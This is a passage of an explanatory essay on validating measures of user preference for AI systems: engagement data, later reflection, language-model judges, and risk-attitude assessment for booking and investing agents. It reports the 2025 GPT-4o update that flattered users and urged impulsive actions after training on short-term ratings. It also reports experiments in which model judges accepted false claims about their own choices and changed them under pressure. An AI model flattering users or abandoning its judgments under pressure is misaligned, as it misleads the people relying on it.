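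The 94% for flu vaccination is impressive, but the 90% in the 2022 screening study is slightly worse than guessing that everyone would attend. The predictions beat the best single guess in six of the 12 sets of decisions that Zhang and colleagues list. This comparison is demanding, because someone planning a new service may not know whether most people will accept it. Their alternative to an experiment may then be expert opinion or an expensive pilot.

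The pooled figures are also less certain than their confidence intervals suggest. In two of the studies, researchers learned the real choices of only about a quarter of the people who answered the questions. The two reviews report different numbers of decisions for one treatment in a study of sleep apnoea: Quaife and colleagues count 49, and Zhang and colleagues count 138.

Answers to hypothetical questions can fail to predict what people do because they give too little weight to something that matters in practice. One Dutch experiment predicted that 58.5% of breast cancer patients would choose a hospital known for its high quality of care, but only 21.7% did, and most went to hospitals nearby. A chatbot developer could make a similar mistake by showing users a finished short answer and a finished long one side by side. In the product, the long answer may take ten seconds more to appear,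 and users who preferred it in the test may not want to wait.

### Engagement as evidence of preference

Real behaviour is a better criterion than stated intention for predicting behaviour, but it is less clearly better for measuring what users value. A listener who plays the same playlist every morning may love it, or may never have looked for another. Someone who spends two minutes on a chatbot's answer may find it absorbing or hard to follow, and a user may ask a follow-up question out of interest or because the first answer failed.

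In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) tried to work out how much evidence each kind of behaviour provides of what users value. They used three days of data on notifications that Twitter sent to its users. They treated whether a user values a notification as a hidden variable that affects whether the user opens it, replies and so on. To connect this variable to the data, they assumed that users never value a notification on which they press "See less often", a button they call the anchor.

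To illustrate the anchor with made-up numbers, suppose users press the button on 10% of unwanted notifications and on no others. If they press it on 7% of the notifications they open, then 70% of those are unwanted. But people may have to open a notification to find out whether they want it, which makes them more likely to press the button afterwards. If they press it on 20% of the unwanted notifications they open, the same 7% means that only 35% of opened notifications are unwanted.

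The researchers had this problem with their own data. They assumed that users value half of all notifications. A model that left out the link between opening a notification and pressing the button gave a probability of only 0.32 that a user valued a notification they had clicked on, so a click counted as evidence that the user did not value it. With the link added, the probability was 0.65 for a click, 0.77 for watching a video, 0.93 for replying and 0.95 for staying on the tweet for more than 12 seconds.

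Milli and colleagues treat the fact that these results look sensible as evidence for the model. This evidence is fairly weak because they added the link after the earlier results had looked wrong. To estimate one part of the model, they also assumed that users valued none of the notifications sent at random. They suggest comparing the model's estimates with users' answers about which content they value, but they don't do this in their evaluation.

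Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did ask users in a later study, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

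The tweets the algorithm selected were angrier than the recent tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations), more partisan (0.24) and more hostile to political opponents (0.24). Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm picked. Yet earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed. A developer who judged the algorithm by time spent would therefore have considered it a success.

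The researchers also assembled a third feed from the tweets each person said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more content that agreed with the person's existing views. Nobody used this feed, so the study can't show whether people would have been more satisfied with it after a month. People may also say they want calmer content because that answer seems more respectable.

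Developers can test whether behaviour reflects a preference by giving users an alternative. For example, they could show a "make this shorter" button to a random half of a chatbot's users. If many of those users press it, the time they previously spent reading long answers was poor evidence that they liked long answers.

### Flattery and short-term feedback

Ratings that users give inside a product are closer to an opinion than clicks are, but they usually record a first reaction. OpenAI learned this from an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the update made the model noticeably more eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later.

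OpenAI wrote in its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The GPT-4o update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its second statement, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI wrote that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

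In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, OpenAI lists changes to how it used feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the flattery when combined with the others. OpenAI does not claim that the ratings alone caused the flattery, and its public account doesn't show how much they contributed.

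The tests before release also failed to stop the update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report on the case, says that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off". The company launched it anyway because of positive results from A/B tests, in which some users received the new version and others the old one. If the A/B tests recorded the same kind of quick reaction as the ratings, they were not an independent check.

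Asking users again later could have revealed a difference. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 80% of flattering answers and 70% of candid ones. A week later, after acting on the advice, they say that 50% of the flattering answers and 65% of the candid ones were good. Flattery leads by 10 points in the immediate ratings but trails by 15 in the later ones. The developer should re-survey a random sample of the original users and try to reach those who have stopped using the product, because people who were badly misled may be among them.

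### Later reflection as a criterion

A later judgment is arguably just another elicited answer. The user may have forgotten the details, want to defend the original choice, or blame sensible advice for an outcome caused by bad luck. Wu's swapping experiment, in which people justified choices they had never made, supports this objection. Wu also cites earlier research in which experimenters changed how people intended to vote by secretly reversing their answers about politics. Asking people to reflect can therefore create an opinion as well as reveal one.

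Agreement between the two answers doesn't show which is better. Suppose a user's first choice matches their deep preference 80% of the time and their later judgment matches it 90% of the time, with independent errors. The two answers will agree 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and they would agree just as often if the two accuracy rates were swapped. If half of the users repeat their first choice, agreement rises to 87%, even though the later judgments are less accurate overall.

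Later judgments have an advantage when users have learned something relevant in the meantime. A programmer who picked the answer with the more elegant code may change their mind when it fails to run. The developer can test whether new information explains such changes by randomly choosing which users see the result of running the code before they judge the answers again. If only those users change their minds, and they move toward the answer that worked, the change reflects what they learned about the code. If both groups change equally, forgetting or mood is a more likely cause.

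For some tasks, an outcome can replace the user's opinion, such as whether code runs or whether a booking was for the right date. But no such outcome shows how much detail a person likes, and the developer has to decide how much information and time to think users should have before their endorsement counts. That decision is partly about values, and more data won't settle it. It is best to state the decision in the claim that the method is meant to support, and to report immediate choices, behaviour and later judgments separately when they conflict.

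### Models that answer in users' place

Collecting later judgments is slow, so developers often ask a language model to compare answers instead. A model used this way is called a language-model judge. If it also receives information about a particular person and has to predict that person's choices, it is called a simulated user. The obvious first way to evaluate either is to compare its choices with the user's own.

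*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests how well models predict users' choices, using 291 strong preferences between an answer that drew on the user's personal memories and one that didn't. Users chose the personalised answer 45.0% of the time, so always predicting the non-personalised answer would be right 55.0% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched users' choices 58.1% of the time when it judged directly, and 59.6% when it also received written criteria derived from other users' preferences. (The paper's introduction gives 59.6% for the direct judge, but its results table gives 58.1%.) Skywork, an existing reward model, matched users' choices 58.8% of the time without the user's memories and 52.9% with them.

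With 291 comparisons, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so none of these results is clearly better than the 55.0% baseline. Both automatic methods also chose the personalised answer much more often than users did. The last two columns of the table follow from the accuracy and from how often each method chose that answer:

| Method, with the user's memories | Accuracy | Chose the personalised answer | Sensitivity to a preference for the personalised answer | Specificity |
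|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict the other answer | 55.0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, judging in both orders | 57.9% | 67.2% | 77.9% | 41.5% |
| Skywork | 52.9% | 81.1% | 87.8% | 24.4% |

The judge predicts users' choices somewhat better than chance, since its sensitivity and specificity add up to 119% and chance would give 100%. But a developer who used it to decide whether to personalise answers would reach the wrong conclusion, because the judge chose the personalised answer in about two thirds of the comparisons, while most users preferred the one that wasn't personalised. Running the judge on more comparisons would make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

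If the developer has tested the judge on a sample of real users, a standard formula can correct its overall result:

$$\text{users' share} = \frac{\text{judge's share} - (1 - \text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

For GPT-5.2, this gives (0.672 − 0.585)/0.194 ≈ 45%, as it must, because the sensitivity and specificity come from the same data. On new comparisons, the correction magnifies errors about fivefold, so a chance rise of 3 points in the judge's share would raise the estimate for users by about 15 points. The formula also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but they may change if the new answers are of a different kind.

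Even a consistent judge needs to be checked against users' choices. Skywork's weights are fixed, so it scores the same answer the same way every time. In a test-retest study, it would look far more reliable than the users, who repeated only about three quarters of their strong choices. Yet with the memories included, it predicted those choices slightly less well than a rule that didn't use the answers at all. A majority vote among several judges doesn't solve the problem if they share a bias toward personalised answers.

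Wu tested another kind of consistency in fifteen language models from eight providers. Each model chose between two chatbot answers and explained its choice. In the next message, Wu calmly stated that the model had preferred the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time.

The models could reread their own explanations, so Wu repeated the test with only the choice left in the conversation. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted 51.7% of the false statements, up from 1.5%. The rate rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models, and six still rejected nearly all the false statements, although the abstract presents a jump of this size as a general result. In another condition, the message described the model's choice correctly but explicitly pressured the model to change it. The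 median acceptance rate was then 91.4% across the thirteen models that Wu could compare.

The results under pressure are a good reason to record a judge's verdict before anyone argues with the judge. They matter less when a judge sees each comparison once and receives no reply, as in many automated evaluations. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and newer ones may behave differently. The experiment tested only whether models keep their choices, so a model that never changed its choices could still disagree with users most of the time.

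Training on users' choices seems to work better than relying on an existing judge. The memory study's own reward model was 72.8% accurate on people who were not in its training data. Its accuracy rose to 83.7% on the half of the comparisons where it was most confident, and to 88.8% on the most confident quarter. A developer could use the model's predictions where it is confident and ask users about the rest.

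However, that model gave the most weight to the number of headings and the length of the answer. Users tended to choose the personalised answer when it had more headings or was longer than the alternative. The study recorded only which answer people preferred to receive, so it can't show whether they found such answers more useful or mistook layout and length for quality. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people again after they had used the answers.

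## A complete assessment: measuring a user's attitude to risk

An AI agent that books flights or invests savings has to decide how much risk to take for its user. It can't work this out just from what the user values and how likely each outcome is. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of two coin flips. One pays 10 on heads and costs 1 on tails, and the other pays 1,000,010 on heads and costs 1,000,001 on tails. Both have an average result of 4.5, but few people would think them equally good. A risk-neutral person looks only at the average. A risk-averse person accepts a lower average for more certainty, and a risk-seeking person accepts one for a chance at a better outcome.

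For the booking agent, the claim to test might be: "This score measures how much extra average travel time the user will accept, on personal trips over the next year, to avoid a long delay. The agent will use it to choose between connections." An investing agent needs a separate claim about losing savings over many years, and evidence for one claim may not support the other.

### Three candidate methods

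A developer could start with the list of gambles in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002). Each of the list's ten rows offers a choice between a safer and a riskier gamble, and where people switch to the riskier one shows how risk-averse they are. Such lists are still among the main methods that *Measurement of risk preference* (Holt, 2026) reviews.

A much quicker method is to ask users how willing they are to take risks, from 0 (completely unwilling) to 10 (completely willing). The economist Thomas Dohmen and his colleagues studied this question in a survey of about 22,000 Germans.

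Instead of asking questions, the agent could look at the user's past choices, such as which connections they booked or which shares they bought.

### Working through the gamble list

Option A pays either $2.00 or $1.60, and option B pays either $3.85 or $0.10. In each row the chance of the higher payoff is the same for both options. It rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the tenth. These are the middle rows:

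| Row | Chance of the higher payoff | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B | Risk-neutral user | Risk-averse user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | $1.72 | $1.23 | A | A |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 | A | A |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 | B | A |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 | B | A |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 | B | B |

The risk-neutral user takes the safe option four times and then switches. The risk-averse user in the last column values money by its square root, so $4 is worth only twice as much as $1. In row 6, option A is worth 0.6 × √2.00 + 0.4 × √1.60 ≈ 1.35 to this user, and option B 0.6 × √3.85 + 0.4 × √0.10 ≈ 1.30. The user therefore stays with A in row 6 and switches to B in row 7, after six safe choices.

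Holt and Laury express risk aversion with a more general formula, in which the value of an amount *x* is

$$u(x) = \frac{x^{1-r}}{1-r}$$

The coefficient *r* is 0 for a risk-neutral person, positive for a risk-averse one and negative for a risk-seeking one. The square root corresponds to *r* = 0.5. Each number of safe choices gives a range for *r*, and the formula then implies how much certain money the person would accept in place of a coin flip for $1,000 or nothing:

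| Safe choices | Range of *r* | Equivalent certain amount | Share of people, original payoffs | Share of people, payoffs 20 times as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.49 to −0.15 | $547 to $628 | 6% | 4% |
| 4 | −0.15 to 0.15 | $442 to $547 | 26% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.15 to 0.41 | $309 to $442 | 26% | 19% |
| 6 | 0.41 to 0.68 | $115 to $309 | 23% | 23% |
| 7 | 0.68 to 0.97 | Less than $115 | 13% | 22% |

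Suppose a risk-neutral user picks A in row 5 by mistake. The count rises from four to five, and the estimate moves to the next range. Using the middle of each range, an agent would now accept about $380 for the coin flip instead of $500. A mistake in row 4 would have made the same user look risk-seeking. The size of the effect depends on the outcomes. For a coin flip between $500 and $1,500, the mistake in row 5 lowers the amount the agent would accept only from $1,000 to about $963.

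In the first low-payoff round, 28 of 212 people made the mistake of going back to A after choosing B. Holt and Laury kept them in the analysis and counted their safe choices.

Slips also bias the count of safe choices towards five. Someone who tosses a coin in every row makes five safe choices on average and so looks slightly risk-averse. If a user makes an error in 10% of rows, a true count of eight becomes 7.4 on average and a true count of two becomes 2.6. This bias is probably greatest for people who find probabilities difficult. A review of the evidence by Mechera‑Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022) reaches the conclusion stated in its title, *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*.

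### Do the answers repeat?

Holt and Laury gave most participants the low-payoff list at the beginning and the end of the session. Almost half made the same number of safe choices both times, whereas about 21% would have done so if the two counts had been unrelated. Most of the others changed their count by one. The second list therefore gave about half the participants a different range of *r*. They had faced much larger payoffs between the two lists, but this hardly changed the average count.

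The best evidence on longer periods comes from Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*. They combined 358 measures of people's attitudes to risk from long-running surveys with a total of 579,114 respondents. To separate noise from real change, they modelled the correlation between two rounds *t* years apart as

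$$r_t = R\,\bigl[1 - c\,(1 - s^t)\bigr]$$

where *R* is reliability, *c* is the share of the repeatable variance that can change over time, and *s* is how stable that share is from one year to the next. With no time between rounds, the correlation equals *R*. The estimates were:

| Type of measure | Reliability | 95% interval | Lowest and highest area of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated willingness to take risks | 0.61 | 0.52 to 0.70 | 0.52 (work), 0.66 (recreation) |
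| Self-reported frequency of risky activities | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 0.18 (ethics), 0.91 (smoking) |
| Behavioural tasks, such as gambles | 0.25 | 0.17 to 0.34 | 0.21 (insurance), 0.33 (investment) |

By the Spearman-Brown formula, a developer would need about five behavioural tasks to match the reliability of one self-rating, even though most of the self-ratings are single questions and most of the tasks already contain several choices.

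Well-designed gambles can be more reliable than average. *Measuring time and risk preferences* reports high reliability and remarkable stability for its two choice tasks. A developer should therefore measure the reliability of the specific task rather than assume it is 0.25.

A reliability of 0.61 is good enough to compare groups but leaves a lot of noise in one person's score. If ratings from 0 to 10 have a standard deviation of 2.4 across users, the standard error of measurement is 2.4 × √0.39 ≈ 1.5 points. A user who would average 7.5 over many repetitions of the question would answer 7 or 8 only about half the time. Averaging the answers to three differently worded questions would raise the reliability to 0.82 if their errors were independent.

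### Do the methods agree?

Bagaïni and colleagues also combined the correlations between different measures taken in the same survey round. The overall average was only 0.17. The last column below applies Spearman's correction for noise, using the reliabilities above:

| Pair of measures | Average correlation | Corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|
| Two self-ratings | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Two behavioural tasks | 0.20 | 0.80 |
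| Self-rating and behavioural task | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Self-rating and frequency of risky activities | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Behavioural task and frequency of risky activities | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Noise could explain much of the disagreement between behavioural tasks, but not the gap between self-ratings and what people report doing. The corrected figures are rough because they use reliabilities and correlations averaged over different sets of measures, and they may be too high if answers given in one sitting share errors.

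Bagaïni and colleagues doubt that noise is the main cause of the disagreement, because the reliability of the measures explained less than 1% of the variation in their correlations. But that result is about why some pairs of measures agree more than others. It doesn't show how far noise lowers the correlations in general, so the effect in the second row of the table could still be present.

Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017), in *The risk elicitation puzzle*, compared six behavioural tasks on the same 1,507 people, who played for real money. The Holt and Laury gambles correlated 0.34 with another list of gambles but only 0.06 with a card game. The share of people classed as risk-seeking ranged from 0% in a balloon-inflating task to 79% in the card game. Just over half of the participants (53%) got the same label, risk-averse or risk-seeking, in at least five of the six tasks, compared with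 about 50% when the researchers shuffled the results between people.

Differences in numeracy did not account for the inconsistency, and correcting for measurement error did little to change the overall results. Pedroni and colleagues suggest that people may construct their risk preferences during each task, using different strategies in different tasks.

Renato Frey and other members of the team gave the same participants 39 measures, including self-ratings and questions about real activities. They reported in 2017 that self-ratings and behavioural tasks were only weakly related. The self-reports did share a general factor, which was stable over six months in a subsample of 109 people and was related to activities such as smoking. This is the best evidence for a general attitude to risk, but the factor came from many questions, so an agent that asks only one will measure it less well.

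### Reliability or validity?

Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss the disagreement between methods under reliability. They draw on Holt and Laury's survey, *Assessment and Estimation of Risk Preferences* (2014), in which the two found it troubling that even the ranking of people by risk aversion changes from one method to another. In psychometrics, however, agreement between different methods is convergent evidence of validity.

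Asking a user about more gambles will help if the answers are merely noisy, but not if the gambles measure a different attitude from the one the developer wants to measure.

The correlation of 0.15 between self-ratings and gambles is no reason to prefer self-ratings, because low agreement between two methods counts against both. Self-ratings are more repeatable (0.61, against 0.25 for gambles), which is a reason to prefer them, but a repeatable self-rating could still reflect how adventurous people like to think they are.

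Variation between contexts also needs separate treatment. Someone may reach the airport at the last minute and still keep all their savings in bonds. A method that gives this person different scores for travel and investing may be working correctly, because the context has changed in a relevant way.

### Real and hypothetical money

An agent's setup questions will normally be hypothetical. To find out whether this matters, Holt and Laury multiplied the payoffs by 20, 50 and 90. In the largest version, the risky option paid $346.50 or $9. Most participants answered the hypothetical version of the larger gambles before the real one, so practice could have affected the comparison. The economist Glenn Harrison and his colleagues pointed out that the order of the tasks could also have exaggerated the effect of higher stakes. Holt and Laury, in a 2005 sequel also titled *Risk Aversion and Incentive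 Effects*, therefore ran a new experiment in which 168 of the 216 participants saw only one version of the list. The average numbers of safe choices, leaving out the other 48 participants, were:

| Experiment | Payoffs | Real money | Hypothetical money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Original | 5.2 | Not tested |
| 2002 | 20 times | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| 2002 | 50 times | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 2002 | 90 times | 7.2 | 5.3 |
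| 2005, one version each | Original | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| 2005, one version each | 20 times | 6.7 | 5.7 |

People became more cautious as the stakes rose when the money was real, but hardly reacted when it was hypothetical, so the hypothetical list fails a sensitivity test. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude from the 2002 experiment that hypothetical choices don't predict actual ones. The 2005 results support a narrower conclusion, because the averages for real and hypothetical money were almost the same at the original payoffs. But those averages come from different people, so they don't show whether an individual would answer both versions the same way.

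Of the 93 people who answered both the hypothetical and real-money versions at 20 times the original payoffs, 44 made more safe choices with real money, 42 made the same number and 7 made fewer. A developer therefore can't correct hypothetical answers by adding one safe choice to everyone's count.

Even when people are paid for their choices, their measured attitude to risk can depend on the rule for deciding which choices to pay out. Cox, Sadiraj and Schmidt kept the gambles the same and changed only this rule, and the risk preferences people revealed differed greatly.

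The results with real money also mean that an agent can't apply an *r* measured on small gambles to large ones. When all the payoffs were multiplied by 90, people switched about two rows later. If *r* were constant, they would have switched at the same row, because the value of both options would have grown by the same factor. An investing agent would have to extrapolate much further, from a few dollars to someone's life savings.

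The self-rating avoids this calculation because it doesn't mention stakes. But for the same reason, it can't show whether a user who would risk a $50 rebooking fee would also risk $5,000.

### From one area of life to another

Dohmen and his colleagues also asked people to rate their willingness to take risks in particular areas, such as driving, health and financial matters. These ratings correlated with each other at about 0.5. A single component accounted for about 60% of the variation, which Clatterbuck and colleagues cite as a sign of one underlying trait. This figure adds little information beyond the correlations, because if six ratings all correlate at 0.5 with each other, a single component must account for (1 + 5 × 0.5)/6 ≈ 58% of their variance.

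With a correlation of 0.5, predictions about one person can be far off. Suppose that general ratings and travel ratings both average 4.5, with a standard deviation of 2.4 and a roughly normal distribution. If a user rates their general willingness to take risks at 9, the best guess for their travel rating is 4.5 + 0.5 × 4.5 = 6.75. They have about a 45% chance of rating travel at 6 or less, and only about a 20% chance of rating it at 9 or 10. An agent that assumed the general rating applied to travel would probably book this person too many tight connections.

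The correlation of 0.5 may overstate how similar the attitudes are, because people answered all the questions on the same scale, but noise in each rating lowers the correlation. Either way, asking about travel directly takes only a few seconds.

### Do the answers predict real behaviour?

Clatterbuck and colleagues are optimistic about general self-ratings, partly because Dohmen's team found that they were related to smoking, traffic offences, occupation, sport and moving to another region. The self-ratings also predicted behaviour in experiments with real payoffs. But in a sample of 22,000, even a correlation of 0.02 is statistically significant, so a relationship that helps describe a population can be almost useless for choosing one person's flight.

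If two normally distributed measures correlate at ρ, the chance that they place someone in the same half of the population is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

For the average correlation of 0.15 between self-ratings and behavioural tasks, this gives 55%. For the correlation of 0.06 between self-ratings and risky activities, it gives 52%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Behaviour in the same area of life as the question may be easier to predict. Risky activities are also an imperfect criterion because they depend on opportunity and addiction as well as attitude. For example, someone without a car cannot drive recklessly. Bagaïni and colleagues say that some self-ratings have predicted real outcomes but that too few studies have tested this. They recommend testing against records such as hospital visits and share portfolios.

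Gambles have some value for measuring attitudes to risk in financial decisions. In *Measuring time and risk preferences*, estimates from choice tasks correlated well with people's reports of their financial decisions but were largely unrelated to their decisions in other areas.

Past choices are probably the best guide to future choices of the same kind, but the agent has to know what the alternatives were. A user who took a short layover on two of ten trips may dislike the risk, but if only those two trips offered one, the user took it every time.

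The agent also has to know what the user believed about the odds. Suppose a user saves 3 hours by booking a short layover if all goes well, but loses 12 hours if they miss the connection. A risk-neutral traveller should book it whenever the chance of missing the connection is below 20%, the point at which the expected gain equals the expected loss (0.8 × 3 = 0.2 × 12). If the real chance is 10%, a user who declines looks risk-averse. But if the user thinks it is 25%, they may be risk-neutral and misinformed. Showing the probability before each choice removes much of this ambiguity.

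### Testing the recommended approach

Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against fitting a model of the user's risk attitude to hypothetical gambles. They propose asking the 0 to 10 question and sorting users into five categories, each with a ready-made agent. In their example, the agent decides how early the user should arrive for an international flight:

| Rating | Category | Arrival before the flight |
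|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Extreme risk aversion | 6 hours |
| 2–3 | Additional risk aversion | 4 hours |
| 4–6 | Default | 3 hours |
| 7–8 | Additional risk love | 2 hours |
| 9–10 | Extreme risk love | 1 hour |

The agent then learns from the user's choices and feedback in each domain separately, so that what it learns about flights doesn't affect how it handles investments.

The advice against hypothetical gambles is well supported for large sums. For small sums, the evidence of bias is weak, and the main objections are that the answers are noisy and that answering ten questions about probabilities takes effort.

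Broad categories stop a developer from claiming too much precision, but a user's score near a boundary can cross it by chance, which moves their arrival time by at least an hour. A smoother rule would start at three hours and adjust by a few minutes for each point on the scale.

The weakest step is choosing an action based on the rating. Clatterbuck and colleagues offer the arrival times as an illustration, and say that a developer could set such labels using expert judgment or data. Neither the reliability of the rating nor its correlation with other measures shows that someone who answers 2 wants to spend four hours at an airport. That person may be afraid of missing flights, or may have been thinking about a different kind of risk, such as skydiving.

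The data therefore don't support using the general self-rating alone for individual decisions, but it can be a reasonable first guess. The model behind adaptive questions can be used to estimate roughly how much information the rating provides. Suppose users' attitudes to travel risk have a variance of 1 on the log-odds scale, so the agent starts with a precision of 1. A rating that correlates 0.5 with the attitude reduces the variance to 0.75, which raises the precision to 1/0.75 ≈ 1.33. An ideally chosen comparison adds 0.25 to the precision, so the rating provides as much information as about 1.3 such comparisons. If the correlation is only 0.15, the rating provides less than a tenth as much information as one comparison.

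This calculation supports the last part of the proposal, learning within each domain, more strongly than the first part. After a few informative bookings, the user's initial answers hardly matter. The agent still has to offer real alternatives during those bookings, because it will learn nothing from a user who always accepts its first suggestion.

### The completed assessment

The figures for observed choices in this table come from people's reports of risky activities, since logs of bookings or trades may behave differently.

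| Check | Hypothetical gamble list | General self-rating, 0 to 10 | Observed choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Attitude to small monetary risks with known odds | Willingness to take risks, as users see themselves | Attitude in one domain, mixed with beliefs, budget and available options |
| Repeatability | Low for behavioural tasks in general (0.25), though some do much better | Moderate (0.61) | Moderate on average (0.60) but very uneven (0.18 to 0.91) |
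| Agreement | 0.15 between behavioural tasks and self-ratings | 0.15 with behavioural tasks, 0.06 with risky activities | 0.02 with behavioural tasks, 0.06 with self-ratings |
| Sensitivity | Responds to the odds but hardly to large stakes | Can't respond to stakes that the question doesn't mention | Can respond to both if the log includes the alternatives |
| Prediction | Some value for financial decisions, little elsewhere | Useful for groups, weak for individuals | Probably the best within the same domain |
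| Cost to the user | Ten choices that require thinking about probabilities | One quick question | No effort, but access to private records |
| Verdict | Don't use for large sums or outside finance | Use only as a first guess | Use as the main source once there are enough informative choices |

A low-stakes agent that books ordinary trips can reasonably start everyone near the default settings and ask one question about travel, such as how willing they are to risk a long delay to save time. The answer should change the settings only slightly. For the first several bookings, the agent can show a safer option and a faster one, with the chance of delay for each, and learn from what the user picks. An early mistake wastes a few hours at most, and the user will usually notice it.

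The assessment could start with a pair of flights that Clatterbuck and colleagues describe. The safer flight has a 40% chance of taking 14 hours and otherwise takes 16, while the riskier one has a 40% chance of taking 8 hours and otherwise takes 20. Both average 15.2 hours, so choosing the safer flight is a sign of risk aversion. Changing the odds would then show how much extra average time the user will accept for greater certainty, which is what the claim is about.

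A high-stakes agent that invests savings can't learn from mistakes in the same way, because the first bad one may be very expensive. It should ask about the actual decision in concrete terms. The brokerage Charles Schwab has published a menu of this kind, which Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce. The last column applies its figures to savings of $50,000:

| Portfolio | Share in stocks | Annual return, 1970–2014 | Largest loss | Largest loss on $50,000 |
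|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 30% | 8.1% | 14.0% | $7,000 |
| Moderate | 60% | 9.4% | 32.3% | $16,150 |
| Aggressive | 80% | 10.0% | 44.4% | $22,200 |

The choice is hypothetical until the user invests, and people may underestimate how they would feel about a real loss. So the agent should also ask the user to rate their willingness to take risks when investing, repeat both questions after a week or two, and compare the results. If the results agree, it can propose the chosen portfolio and ask the user to confirm. If they don't, it should choose the more cautious portfolio for now and explain the disagreement to the user.

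Caution is sensible here because the user may be unable to recover an unexpected loss of $16,150. But at the returns in the table, 20 years in the conservative portfolio would leave the user with about 21% less than the moderate one. The agent should therefore treat the conservative portfolio as temporary, and a developer should not use it to avoid measuring the user's attitude properly. The agent also needs to know how much the user can afford to lose, which none of the three methods measures.

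### Figures to publish

Anyone who publishes an assessment like this should include enough detail for other people to check whether it applies to their own users:

- the exact claim, including the area of life, the size of the stakes and what the agent will do with the score
- who took part, how many dropped out and how many gave contradictory answers
- the test-retest reliability, its confidence interval and the time between rounds
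- the share of users who stayed in the same category, and how much the agent's actions would have changed for the rest
- the correlation with at least one different method, before and after correcting for noise, along with both reliabilities
- the change in the average score when the stakes rise or the money becomes real
- the accuracy, sensitivity and specificity of predictions about real choices, next to the accuracy of giving everyone the default
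- the rule that turns scores into actions, and how often users override those actions.

The override rate is easy to collect and tests every step from question to action. A developer could randomly give half of new users the settings that match their self-rating and the other half the default. If users change 30% of bookings under the default and 29% under the matched settings, the question adds almost nothing, however reliable the answers are. If they change only 15% under the matched settings, the rating is useful for this purpose even though it correlates poorly with gambles. The developer should also count missed flights and later complaints, because some users will accept a bad suggestion without changing it.
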